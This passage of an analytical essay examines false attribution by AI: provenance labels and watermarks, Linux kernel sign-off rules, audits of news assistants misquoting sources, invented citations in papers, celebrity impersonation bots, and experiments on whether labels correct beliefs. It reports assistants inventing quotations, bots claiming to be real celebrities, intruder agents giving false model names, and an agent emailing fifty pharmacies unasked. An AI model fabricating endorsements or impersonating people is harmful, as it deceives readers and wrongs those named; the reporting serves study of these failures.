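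Hidden marks avoid this problem but may disadvantage honest users. In August 2026 Anthropic published details of a watermark in Claude's text, and some users were angry. *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (Masnick, 2026) argues that the European rule will mostly burden people who use these tools properly. Someone who writes in a second language and asks an assistant to tidy a job application has deceived nobody, yet an employer with a detector might hold the mark against them. Legislators have made some allowance for this. The EU exempts tools that only assist with standard editing, and until 2029 California exempts systems designed mainly as assistive technology for disabled people.

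The objection is a fair argument against treating a mark as a sign of dishonesty. It also shows that origin is a poor indicator of deception, since the honest applicant's letter would carry the same mark as the false endorsement.

### Authorship in journals and sign-off in the Linux kernel

Some professions had already distinguished helping with a piece of work from taking responsibility for it. In early 2023, several scientific papers listed ChatGPT as an author. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many journals follow, decided that chatbots should not be authors because they cannot be responsible for a work's accuracy, integrity and originality. Under its rules, an author must contribute substantially to the research, help to draft or revise the paper, approve the final version, and agree to be accountable for it. A chatbot can do much of the drafting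 but can't meet the last requirement. Researchers who use one must disclose how they used it.

The committee advises editors to require written permission from everyone named in an acknowledgment, because thanking someone may suggest that they endorse the findings. If an assistant drafts an acknowledgments section and adds a well-known statistician, a note that AI helped with the paper does not correct the impression that the statistician approved of it.

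Programmers working on the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, record the origin of each proposed change in tags, which are short lines at the end of it. The "Signed-off-by" tag certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement that the contributor has the right to submit the code under the project's licence. The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents to add this tag, because only humans can legally certify the statement. The person who submits the code must review it, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility. The purpose is to have an accountable human for every change, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). An assistant that finds a bug must also leave the report to a person for review and never send anything itself, a rule that would have stopped the agent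 that emailed fifty pharmacies.

Other tags record someone else's approval. "Reviewed-by" means the named developer has examined the change and finds it acceptable, and the kernel's general rules require that developer's explicit permission to add the tag. An assistant that added a maintainer's name there without being asked would make a false attribution, even if the contributor openly disclosed using AI.

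The kernel had a separate tag for the AI's help, "Assisted-by", which gave the name and version of the model. In July 2026 developers argued over whether to keep it. Brauner (2026) proposed shortening it to "Assisted-by: LLM", because naming the model gave software companies free advertising. Jeff Layton wanted to drop the tag altogether, partly because not everyone used it. Pinchart (2026) replied that another kernel document still asked contributors to disclose such tools. Stoakes (2026) quotes Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers, as saying that he didn't mind what name people gave but wanted to know when someone was using a language model. By November, the document on coding assistants no longer described the tag, but it still barred AI agents from signing off, so a person had to answer for each change. Nobody in the July exchange had proposed letting agents sign off.

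### What "made by AI" leaves out

Who wrote a text and who approves of it are separate questions. A rule requiring labels on AI text would apply to a quotation that an assistant drafted and the president approved, but not to one that a fraudster invented without AI.

If the vitamin company followed the strictest version of the rule, it would print "This page was written with AI" in large type under "The College recommends a daily capsule for every adult." The label would be true, but the page would still falsely attribute the recommendation to the College. A shopper who read both statements could reasonably conclude that the company had used software to write up something the College really said. Shoppers already know that copywriters write sales pages, and this gives them no reason to think the endorsements are invented.

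Experiments can measure how much such labels lower people's trust in general, but a label that lowers trust in everything on the page isn't much help to a shopper who needs to know which sentence to doubt. Most of the draft may be accurate, including the dose and the price. The label will also become less informative as more companies write with AI, since a notice on nearly every sales page can't help anyone choose between them.

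Some false attributions come from openly automated systems. Google called its summary of the Munich publisher an AI Overview, and subscribers to Expert Review knew that Grammarly was software, so readers would have learned nothing from the label "AI-generated".

### Labels that state non-involvement

Supporters of disclosure can reply that a label could say more than "made by AI", such as "The College did not write, review or approve this page." But that notice disclaims endorsement rather than disclosing origin, and it would be just as useful on a page that a human wrote.

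Disclosure works well for imitation and role-play. A museum's simulated Galileo can carry a notice that the words are invented, and visitors can still enjoy the conversation. Stating beside every Expert Review comment that Julia Angwin had not seen the draft or agreed to take part would have cleared up most of the confusion, but it would also have made the feature much harder to sell.

A notice saying "The College has not recommended these capsules" would work badly on the vitamin page, because it would contradict the sentence above it. Under the FTC's 2013 guidance on online advertising, *.com Disclosures*, a disclosure can qualify a claim, but if it contradicts a material claim, the advertiser has to change the claim itself. A manager who knows enough to write the notice could delete the recommendation instead.

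Another problem with stating that an organization was not involved is that this requires judgment, whereas disclosure was attractive because it required none. The assistant would have to notice that the draft names a real organization and know whether that organization had agreed. If the president had approved the quotation, an automatic notice denying it would itself be false.

The assistant could avoid this by describing only its own knowledge, for example "I have no evidence that the College made this recommendation." That is true whether or not the manager has a signed letter. It is useful to the manager, who can then produce the letter or cut the line. But the statement would look very odd on the finished page, so shoppers would depend on the manager to act on it.

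### When people remove the label

The manager can easily delete a visible notice and has a commercial reason to do so. Hidden marks are harder to remove, but some are lost by accident. For example, a provenance record is attached to a file, so it is lost when someone copies a paragraph from that file into a website. TechInformed reports that the coalition behind C2PA, the leading standard for such records, accepts that people can strip them out. The standard's cryptography can reveal tampering with a record but can't stop someone from removing it. A watermark in the choice of words can survive copying, though a shopper would need special software to detect it.

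Some laws put the burden on the AI company. California, for example, requires hidden disclosures that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with". Other laws forbid people from removing disclosures. China prohibits maliciously deleting, altering, forging or hiding labels, and supplying tools for doing so. Newsom signed a ban on deleting digital watermarks on the same day as SB 1000, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026).

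A ban on removing marks will influence companies that want to comply with the law. It will do less to stop a fraudster, who is already breaking the law by inventing the endorsement and can write the page with a model that adds no marks. The kernel developers had trouble getting complete disclosure even from contributors who did not intend to deceive anyone.

Removing a disclosure can help show that a false suggestion of endorsement was not an honest mistake. Suppose the assistant's draft ended with "The College has not confirmed this recommendation", and the manager cut that line but kept the president's quotation. The manager could no longer claim an honest mistake under California's publicity statute. But the president's lawyers would need the record of the conversation to prove that the manager cut the line, and shoppers would already have bought the capsules by then.

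## How often deployed assistants attribute words or approval falsely

Whether the manager or the AI company should answer for the recommendation falsely attributed to the College depends partly on how often assistants invent endorsements without being asked. If they almost never do, false endorsements are mostly misuse, and it makes sense to hold users responsible. But the product is faulty if assistants regularly add endorsements in response to innocent requests, and telling users to be careful won't fix it.

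No one appears to have published a count of the unrequested endorsements that assistants add to sales copy. The best figures come from answering questions about the news and supplying references, two tasks where a checker can compare what the assistant wrote with a real article or a library catalogue.

### Sourcing errors in answers about the news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on one of the largest audits so far, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries checked answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Working in 14 languages in late May and early June 2025, they put 30 questions from audiences, such as "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", to the free version of each assistant. They added a request to use their own broadcaster's reporting where possible.

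They rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Sourcing problems were the most common, with significant ones in 31% of answers. This category covers claims that the cited source didn't support, sources that nobody could verify, and answers that gave no source. An answer without a source doesn't falsely credit anyone, so the share with false attributions is probably lower than 31%.

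The average also depends heavily on Gemini, which had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the overall figure would have been about 18%.

In one answer, Gemini attributed a claim to Radio France that the broadcaster had never reported. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini replied that, according to Radio France, he allegedly had. It relied on a comedy segment without identifying it as comedy, and it added words to a quotation from that segment. The link beside the claim led to a video from the British newspaper The Telegraph that contained none of this.

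Journalists can readily notice when an answer misrepresents their own employer's reporting. But the broadcasters are also campaigning for tighter rules on AI companies, so they had a stake in the results. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, an earlier study also run by journalists, compared eight AI search engines and concluded that all of them cited news badly. The EBU's request for a particular broadcaster's material may also have increased the number of false credits, because it gave assistants a reason to mention the broadcaster even when they found nothing suitable.

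### Altered and invented quotations

The journalists assessed direct quotations separately. Of the 1,053 answers that contained any, about 126 (12%) had significant problems with them. That is just under 5% of all the answers the journalists rated. Among answers with quotations, the rate was 20% for Gemini and only 4% for Copilot, which also quoted people least often.

Some of the quotations seem to have been invented. When the BBC asked about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity attributed a statement to a city council spokesperson that the BBC's journalists could not find in the cited article or anywhere else. The same answer misquoted Sharon Graham, the general secretary of the Unite union. She had spoken of "savage pay cuts of up to £8,000 with no mitigation", which Perplexity changed to "drastic pay reductions of up to £8,000 without any compensation". In another answer,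 ChatGPT reported that Volodymyr Zelensky had called a minerals deal "balanced and fair", although the cited article correctly attributed those words to Yulia Svyrydenko, then Ukraine's economy minister.

The statement attributed to the council is the most serious of these errors, because the council may never have taken that position. Graham's altered quotation mostly keeps her meaning, though a union leader who says "savage" during a dispute probably chose the word carefully. An AI company could automatically catch errors like those in the Graham and Zelensky quotations by comparing the quoted words and the speaker's name with the cited page, which had both right. It could catch the council's statement the same way if it treated a missing quotation as a reason to delete the sentence.

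### Whether newer models do better

The BBC had audited the same four assistants in December 2024. The EBU compared only the BBC's part of each study and found that the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% (of 362 answers) to 37% (of 237). This is probably a real improvement, especially as the BBC used mostly paid versions the first time and free ones the second. The share with significant accuracy problems fell less, from 31% to 25%, and with so few answers that difference could be chance.

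The models behind those answers, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are now old. No repeat of the audit seems to have appeared in 2026. In July, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), a report on an EBU event in Geneva, still cited the October 2025 results.

Two studies from 2026 tested newer models on news, but neither counted false quotations. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) put 2,100 multiple-choice questions to six chatbots, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro, over two weeks in February. The questions came from same-day BBC reporting in six languages. The chatbots answered 88.1% correctly, and the best exceeded 95%.

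Three language models then sorted the 1,497 errors by cause. In 67 of them, the chatbot had attached a fact to the wrong person, organization or place. That is about one in 190 of all answers. But the chatbot had to choose between five printed options, so it couldn't make up a quotation of its own. When the researchers removed the options in a one-day trial, accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points.

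The chatbots' accuracy fell much further, to between 19% and 70%, when a question contained a small false detail. The most easily misled chatbot accepted the false detail 64% of the time. So if a manager tells the assistant in good faith that the College recommends the capsules, the assistant may repeat the false endorsement rather than correct it.

*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) tested four models current in May 2026 on 3,135 prompts about politics and current events. The models could search the web. Software built on two OpenAI models, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, checked each factual claim in the answers. GPT-5.5 was also one of the four models tested, so the comparison may favour ChatGPT.

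| Model | Answers with at least one false claim | Average number of claims per answer | Average share of claims that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 8.9% | 13.9 | 0.85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.6% | 11.5 | 3.07% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41.1% | 17.0 | 4.30% |
| Grok 4.3 | 42.9% | 19.0 | 3.62% |

Most of these false claims are probably ordinary factual errors, not false attributions. The figures may also be somewhat high, because the checking software tended to reject claims that human fact-checkers accepted. The fact-checkers agreed with one another only moderately. One disputed claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a legitimacy problem.

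*NewsBench* also scored the quality of the sources that each model cited, though it does not yet deduct points for invented sources. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best score, 81.5 out of 100, but it also had the second-largest share of answers with a false claim, after Grok. Citations to reputable sources are therefore weak evidence that an answer is right.

The results can't extend the BBC's comparison into 2026 because Wilde and colleagues counted an answer as faulty if it contained any false claim, however small, whereas the broadcasters' journalists decided which problems were significant. The evidence suggests that assistants got better at answering news questions between late 2024 and early 2026, but it doesn't show whether they became less likely to attribute invented words to real people.

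### Invented references with real authors

References are easier to check than quotations, because the cited work either exists or doesn't. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked for non-existent titles among 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Most of the papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, where researchers post papers before journals review them. The rest were journal articles in PubMed Central, an archive of medical and biological research.

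Some references always fail to match any database, because they contain typing errors or cite obscure works. The share that failed was stable until late 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and rose sharply from 2023. The researchers used the increase over the old level to estimate how many references a model had invented. By August 2025, the estimate was between 0.2% and 0.4% of references in three of the four collections, and 1.9% in the fourth, SSRN, which covers social science and law. If the trend continued to December, the four collections gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025. The method can't prove that any particular reference is invented.

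The pattern looks more like a product fault that careless users let through than deliberate misuse. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references failed to match grew by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half failed grew by only 0.1 points. Researchers who accept a few bad suggestions from an assistant would produce this pattern, whereas people who fake whole papers would probably produce more papers in which at least half the references fail.

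Reviewers and editors also missed most of the errors. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv papers with unmatched references to publication, and estimate that 85.3% of the invented references were still in the journal version. Journals have better tools for checking a reference than a small company has for checking an endorsement, so it seems optimistic to rely on the manager to notice that the College never recommended the capsules.

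An invented reference is a false attribution only if it carries a real person's name, and often it doesn't. In the arXiv papers, the names on invented references were 22% less likely than usual to match any known researcher. Those that did match tended to belong to prominent researchers, with 69% more publications and 58% more citations than researchers named on comparable real references. This is probably because prominent names appear more often in the text that models are trained on. An assistant may cite a famous medical college as the authority for the vitamin page for the same reason.

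Zhao and colleagues checked only whether titles existed, so their estimate leaves out real titles with the wrong authors. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of papers about computing education, found a reference with a real paper's title, venue and identifier, but the listed authors were all prominent people in the field who had not written the paper. The study found 30 invented references in 14 papers. One conference accounted for 17 of them in 2026, up from 3 the year before.

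References that mix true and false details are fairly common. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* describes an analysis of 100 invented references in papers from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of these, 66 were entirely made up and 27 combined real details with corrupted ones.

Invented references were still becoming more common in published papers in early 2026. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) summarises a study in The Lancet that found a fabricated reference in one in 2,828 biomedical papers from 2023, one in 458 from 2025 and one in 277 from the first weeks of 2026. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined all the papers from three conferences for specialists in language technology in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 had at least one invented reference, and half of those were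 from the most recent conference.

Far more researchers now use the models, so this doesn't mean that the models got worse. Some studies try to measure the models directly by asking them for references and checking each one. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) tested ten models and found that the share of references that didn't exist ranged from 11.4% (GPT-5-mini) to 56.8% (Claude Haiku 4.5). *GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 models and found a range of 14% to 95%, with Claude 4 at 22% and GPT-5 at 51%.

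The measured rate of invented references was more than four times as high for GPT-5 as for GPT-5-mini. This difference more likely comes from how the models were asked for references in the two studies than from the models themselves. In the first study, GPT-5-mini gave 3,555 references, while most of the other models gave between 5,393 and 9,117. A model that leaves out its least certain references will have a lower error rate. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) notes that studies also differ in what they count as an invented reference, which makes them hard to compare. For the same reason, they can't show whether newer models invent fewer references.

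*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* found that models with access to real search results still invented between 3% and 13% of the web addresses they cited. *GhostCite* found no consistent benefit from search across the models it tested.

All of these rates are much higher than the share of invented references in published papers. Researchers still choose most of their references themselves and check at least some of the rest. The number of invented references in print therefore depends on how many people use assistants and how carefully they check, as well as on how often the models err. This number could multiply even while assistants were probably getting better at answering questions about the news.

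### Models that give the wrong name for themselves

Models can also make false statements about which company's product they are. In a security experiment, *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) ran 15 models as agents that tried to break into test services. The services required the agents to name their model to gain access. The agents sent 16,925 names, and 7,854 (46%) named a different model from the agent's own.

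That figure is very weak evidence of what a chatbot tells someone who asks which model it is. An agent posing as an intruder has a reason to hide its identity, and one that must enter a name to continue may try something plausible. The 7,854 also include placeholders and company names given without a model. Because the count is of names, not agents, an agent that kept trying could add many false ones. The result does give services a good reason not to rely on an agent's own statement of what it is, since a disclosure rule that depended on such statements would be easy to defeat.

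### Celebrity chatbots on Meta's platforms

Audits measure how often assistants make false attributions, but only for the questions that researchers chose. Case reports can prove that an assistant has made one outside tests, but they can't show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many similar outputs went unreported.

In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's platforms hosted dozens of chatbots that used the names and likenesses of celebrities, including Taylor Swift and Scarlett Johansson, without permission. During several weeks of testing by Reuters, the bots often insisted they were the real people, which is impersonation however a profile is labeled. Meta's rules prohibited direct impersonation, and the company removed about a dozen of the bots shortly before the story appeared.

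Users had made many of the bots with Meta's tools, which supports holding users responsible, but a Meta employee had made at least three, including two "parody" versions of Swift. Even when users chose Swift's name, the model generated the later, repeated false statements that a bot was Swift. The name and these statements each made the other more misleading.

The rate of false attribution is easy to work out for some products. The names in Grammarly's Expert Review were part of the design, so one subscriber's screen was good evidence of what others saw. Measuring the rate for a chatbot that answers differently each time requires an audit.

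### Quotations from a lawyer and an interview that never took place

Mark Sableman, a media lawyer at the firm Thompson Coburn, learned from a Google alert that an article had attributed an invented quotation to him. In *AI Hallucinated Me. If You Are a Writer, It May Hallucinate You*, Sableman (2026) says the article, about a celebrity libel case, introduced him as a nationally recognized media attorney and quoted him misstating basic libel law. Below the quotation was the title of a piece he had supposedly written, blue and underlined like a link, but nothing opened when he clicked it, and the page's code contained no link.

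The site later attributed a second false quotation to him. It refused to remove that quotation until his firm invoked British data protection law. The rest of the article stayed online.

Sableman concludes that an AI program wrote the article. This is likely, because the supposed author was called George Daniel at the top of his biography and Richard further down, but it is still an inference. Nobody has identified the model or the instructions it received, so although the harm occurred, it is unclear whether the site's operator asked for expert quotations or the model added them unasked.

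Sableman's experience also suggests that case reports probably overrepresent lawyers, journalists and celebrities. He had an alert set for news about his firm, knew enough law to see at once that the quotation was wrong, and had colleagues who could track down the publisher. A school nurse misquoted in the same way might never find out.

ANI, an Indian news agency, sued OpenAI in the Delhi High Court in November 2024. *Defamation in the AI Era*, a survey of such cases by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, describes ANI's allegation that ChatGPT invented material and credited it to the agency, including an interview with a political figure that never took place. Such an interview would falsely attribute words to the political figure and their publication to ANI. OpenAI disputes the court's jurisdiction, and the case was still pending when the survey was written.

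Assistants can also falsely attribute accusations to a public authority. Quinn Emanuel describes a suit by Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, over a Google AI Overview. The company alleges that the overview contained a false claim that the state's attorney general had sued it for deceptive practices, and that the cited sources didn't support this. It says customers cancelled contracts as a result and claims more than $100 million in damages. An accusation that seems to come from an attorney general is likely to do more damage than the same accusation from an anonymous website.

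Complaints like these, including the publishers' suits against Cohere, Perplexity and OpenAI, are weaker evidence than an audit because the claimant chooses which outputs to show the court.

### Public comments from people who did not write them

In 2025 the agency that regulates air quality in the Los Angeles area proposed phasing out gas-powered appliances and received tens of thousands of emails against the plan. The Los Angeles Times reported in early 2026 that more than 20,000 of these emails had come through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform for political campaigns. When agency staff contacted a small number of the supposed senders, at least three said they had not written to it and didn't know about the messages.

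Each of those comments falsely told the agency that a resident opposed the plan. But three denials from a small group can't show how many of the 20,000 were false. Some people forget that they clicked on a campaign's form, and those who didn't reply may differ from those who did. It is also unclear whether a language model wrote the three disowned comments, or how the residents' names came to be on them. Even if a model drafted them, a person or a program still had to add the names and addresses and send them.

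Campaigns have submitted comments in other people's names without using language models. In 2021 New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments sent to the Federal Communications Commission about its 2017 repeal of net neutrality were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies had submitted millions in the names of real people, most of whom had not agreed. Many of the fake comments repeated the same text, which helped people spot them. A language model can word every comment differently, so an agency may have to contact commenters to check that they are real, as the staff in Los Angeles did.

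## What readers believe when they see imitation, disclaimers and labels

Counts of false attributions that reach readers don't measure how many readers believe them. The four views also differ on whether a notice can undo the false impression, which depends on what people believe after reading both the claim and the notice.

A shopper can hold three separate beliefs about the vitamin page: that a machine wrote it, that a daily capsule is good for adults, and that the College recommended the capsules. Someone may doubt the advice, for example, but still believe the College gave it. Most experiments measure only the first or second belief, so their results don't necessarily apply to the third.

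### Whether people can tell an imitation from the person

Readers are poor at recognising machine-written text when they know nothing about its supposed author. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) collected 2,318 judgments from 1,054 people on whether news text came from a human or from one of six models. The average scores for the two kinds of text differed by 0.04 standard deviations, which is close to nothing. (A standard deviation measures how widely the ratings spread around their average.)

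Knowing a person helps readers spot an imitation of them, though less than one might expect. *IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) tested imitations of 12 people built from their private messages. In three-minute text chats, 114 participants talked either to someone they knew or to a model posing as that person, then judged which it was. The best imitation used Llama 3.1, a small open model, with further training on the messages and a searchable memory of them, and it passed as human in 44% of its conversations. Participants judged the real people to be human in only 71% of theirs.

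Models that had only a prompt, a sample chat and the memory did worse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 25% of the time and GPT-4o 5%, largely because they sounded too polished and enthusiastic. But the small model matched Claude after training on only 500 examples, which cost less than $5 in computing. Participants also knew that some of their partners would be machines, a warning that shoppers don't get about the College's president.

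*Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared how well friends and strangers could tell a volunteer's real answers from imitations. The study used ten years of the volunteer's messages to build five imitations on another small model, Qwen2.5-7B. For each of 60 questions, judges ranked the real answer and the five imitations by how likely each was to be genuine. The seven friends ranked the real answer first most often. The five strangers, who had only a basic profile of the volunteer, significantly preferred one of the imitations to the real answer. The study had only one volunteer and twelve judges, but the difference makes sense, since strangers can only judge whether an answer sounds like something a person might say.

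Even friends can struggle to tell each other from imitators over text. In *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026), groups of three friends played a game in which one, the questioner, chatted by text with the other two, one of whom was pretending to be the other. After up to ten minutes, the questioner picked the right person in 17 of 30 rounds, which is not reliably better than guessing. The researchers then had Gemini 1.5 Pro imitate the paper's lead author, using a decade of his messages. His friends chose the machine over a human friend imitating him in 7 of 10 rounds, and chose him over the machine in 13 of 20. Neither result is distinguishable from chance, so the results don't show whether the machine or the human friends imitated him better. Only 6 of the 20 friends said afterwards that they had suspected an AI. Some noticed that it overdid his habits, particularly his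 emojis.

Most readers of the vitamin page have never met the College's president, so an experiment with public figures is a closer comparison. *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures* (Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues, 2024) used 520 answers that 112 politicians, journalists and other guests had given on the BBC debate programme *Question Time*. The researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo the first paragraph of each speaker's Wikipedia article and asked it to answer the same question as if it were that speaker. A representative sample of 948 British adults then rated the answers, believing they all came from the programme.

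Participants rated the imitations as more authentic than the real answers, by 0.66 standard deviations when they saw one answer at a time and by 0.22 when they saw both together. This is probably partly because people ramble when they speak live on television, while the model wrote tidy paragraphs. Participants also judged that about half of the imitations differed in content from what the speaker had said, and that only about a third were similar.

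The experiment also included real answers under the name and biography of a randomly chosen other guest. Participants found these less authentic than either the correctly named answers or the imitations. They were therefore using what they knew about the named speaker to judge whether an answer suited that person. On this evidence, "The College recommends a daily capsule" would be convincing because it is the kind of thing a medical college might say.

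These models are old, and newer ones probably imitate people better. But when Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, asked six newer models, including GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, to imitate 100 Amazon reviewers from samples of their writing, most struggled, as measured by software that compares writing styles. Gemini 3 Pro came closest, but it had copied many phrases and sentences from the samples. No human readers judged the results. Still, an imitation may not need to match someone's style closely to be believed. Readers in the *Question Time* study believed the imitations even though these had a noticeably richer vocabulary than the real answers and rarely included phrases such as "I think".

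### What an AI label changes

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of labels on persuasive text. GPT-4o wrote messages supporting four little-known policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Each of 1,601 Americans read one message with a label crediting an expert AI model, a label crediting a human policy expert, or no label.

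The messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label made almost no difference to this, even though 94.6% of the participants who saw it believed it. Compared with no label, its estimated effect was 0.11 points (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). The label also did not significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

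The messages used evidence and expert endorsement to persuade, which makes the result especially relevant to the vitamin page. However, the researchers had corrected the factual errors, and they did not ask whether readers believed the endorsements. Their label also described the AI as an expert, which may have reassured readers more than a plain "AI-generated" label would have.

Other experiments have found that labels do lower perceived accuracy. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found this in a random sample of British adults, though the label had little other effect. It describes earlier results as mixed, and suggests this may be partly because most studies recruit volunteers from online panels, who may react differently from the wider public.

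Labels have a clearer effect on misleading images. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with AI-made images that journalists or fact-checkers had flagged as misleading. In the first experiment, the label "AI-generated" lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations. "Manipulated" lowered it by 0.27 and "False" by 0.23, although the difference between "False" and "AI-generated" could be due to chance. In the second, a label stating that the image was AI-generated and could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34. These effects are fairly small, and the plain AI label hardly changed whether people said they would share or like the post.

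Because every image in that study was misleading, any label that made people more doubtful would have looked useful. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* by mixing true and false claims with AI-made and human-made images. They asked 1,354 people in Europe and the United States whether they believed 24 posts. When a false claim had an AI-made image, people judged it correctly 84.9% of the time with a label and 82.1% without one. But participants who saw labels were also less likely to believe true claims with AI-made images, and more likely to believe false claims with human-made ones. Overall, these participants were slightly worse at telling true from false, though the difference was only just statistically significant.

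Readers seem to have taken "AI-generated" as a hint that the claim was false. According to The Debrief, in an experiment with science posts and more than 400 participants, AI labels lowered the credibility of correct information and sometimes raised the credibility of misinformation.

### Wording, placement and what goes unlabelled

The wording of a label affects what people infer from it. Höltervennhoff and colleagues describe earlier research in which people understood "AI Generated" as a statement about how content was made, but took "Deepfake" and "Manipulated" to mean that someone intended to deceive them. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reviews work showing that a label's placement and visual form also change what people think it means. Gong, Cui and colleagues (2026) found that unclear labels can make people uncomfortable enough to avoid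 the content.

*Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes a study in which readers reacted better to AI-made news pictures when the outlet said it used them to protect someone's privacy than when it said it used them to save money. They still trusted the outlet less than when it used photographs.

Labels can also affect how readers judge unlabelled items. When some false stories have warnings, readers assume that the others have passed a check. Fact-checking researchers call this the implied truth effect. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence* notes that the effect persists even after researchers explain the labelling policy to participants.

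Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, tested whether putting AI labels on some images makes people more likely to believe unlabelled ones. They showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts, six of them with AI-made or AI-altered images. Two groups saw labels on three of those six, and a control group saw no labels. Belief that the pictured events had happened fell by about 0.27 standard deviations for labelled images and rose by about a fifth of that amount for unlabelled ones.

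A fifth is a small effect for one image, but most feeds contain far more unlabelled images than labelled ones. If these figures held elsewhere, and unlabelled fakes gained as much belief as other unlabelled images, labelling would increase total belief in fakes when there were more than five unlabelled fakes for every labelled one.

The same thing could happen on a single page. If an AI-made photograph of the College's president carries the label that European law requires, a shopper could reasonably assume the unlabelled quotation beside it is genuine. This is a guess, because the experiments above compared separate posts, but it would be easy to test.

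### When people know it is fake

Content can influence people even when they accept a warning about it. Clark and Lewandowsky, in *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings*, ran three experiments with fake videos of people confessing to crimes or moral wrongs. Many participants who had been warned that the video was fake still relied on it when they judged the person's guilt. In the first two experiments, the person was an invented local politician, so participants had no earlier opinion of him.

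PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* reports a similar result for fake videos of politicians. Fact-checks made viewers less likely to think the footage was real but did not repair the damage to the politicians' reputations. That damage mostly faded within a week. A general warning about media literacy had almost no effect.

Both studies show that correcting a belief about where something came from doesn't automatically correct the judgments people based on it. A shopper who learned that the College's recommendation was invented might still vaguely believe that doctors approve of the capsules. However, both studies concern damaging videos, which may be more memorable than a dull sentence about supplements.

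### Older research on sponsorship disclaimers

In 1987 the federal appeals court in New York considered advertisements in which the cable channel Showtime paired its name with that of its rival HBO, in slogans such as "Showtime & HBO. It's Not Either/Or Anymore." The trial judge had allowed Showtime to use the slogans with disclaimers denying a connection between the two. The appeals court was sceptical. It cited consumer research by Jacob Jacoby and Robert Raskopf, among others, which had concluded that disclaimers are generally ineffective, especially short ones that depend on "no" or "not". It held that a company relying on a disclaimer has a heavy burden to show that it would significantly reduce confusion.

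The FTC has tested notices on advertisements with customer testimonials. According to its endorsement guides, one notice read "Results not typical", and a stronger one warned that readers were unlikely to get similar results. Both were clear and prominent, but neither did enough to stop people from thinking the results were typical.

That belief was about what a product does rather than who approved it, but it still suggests that a disclaimer in small print may not correct the claim above it. This is probably because readers remember the claim better than the denial, or assume that lawyers required the notice and it doesn't mean much.

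### An experiment on approval

None of the AI experiments above measured whether readers thought a named party had approved of something. Herbold and colleagues came closest by asking whether a named person had really given an answer. But if the president had written the words on the vitamin page years ago about something else, shoppers who correctly believed the president wrote them would still be wrong to think the president endorsed the vitamins.

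The missing experiment is simple. Researchers would randomly assign each participant to see one of three versions of the same sales page, then ask whether any outside organization had approved the capsules and, if so, which one. The figures in this table are invented.

| Version | Sentence on the page | Notice beside it | Believe the College approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No name | "We recommend a daily capsule for every adult." | None | 10% |
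| Name | "The College recommends a daily capsule for every adult." | None | 60% |
| Name and disclaimer | "The College recommends a daily capsule for every adult." | "The College did not write, review or approve this page." | 35% |

The version without a name is needed because some people will guess that a medical body approves of any vitamin, especially if the question mentions such a body. In this example, the name raises false belief by 50 percentage points and the disclaimer lowers it by 25, so half of that increase remains.

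Researchers would need about 390 people for each version to have a good chance of detecting a ten-point difference. The total would be under 1,200, fewer than Gallegos and colleagues recruited. Surveys of shoppers for trademark lawsuits have included questions about sponsorship for decades, so suitable questions already exist.

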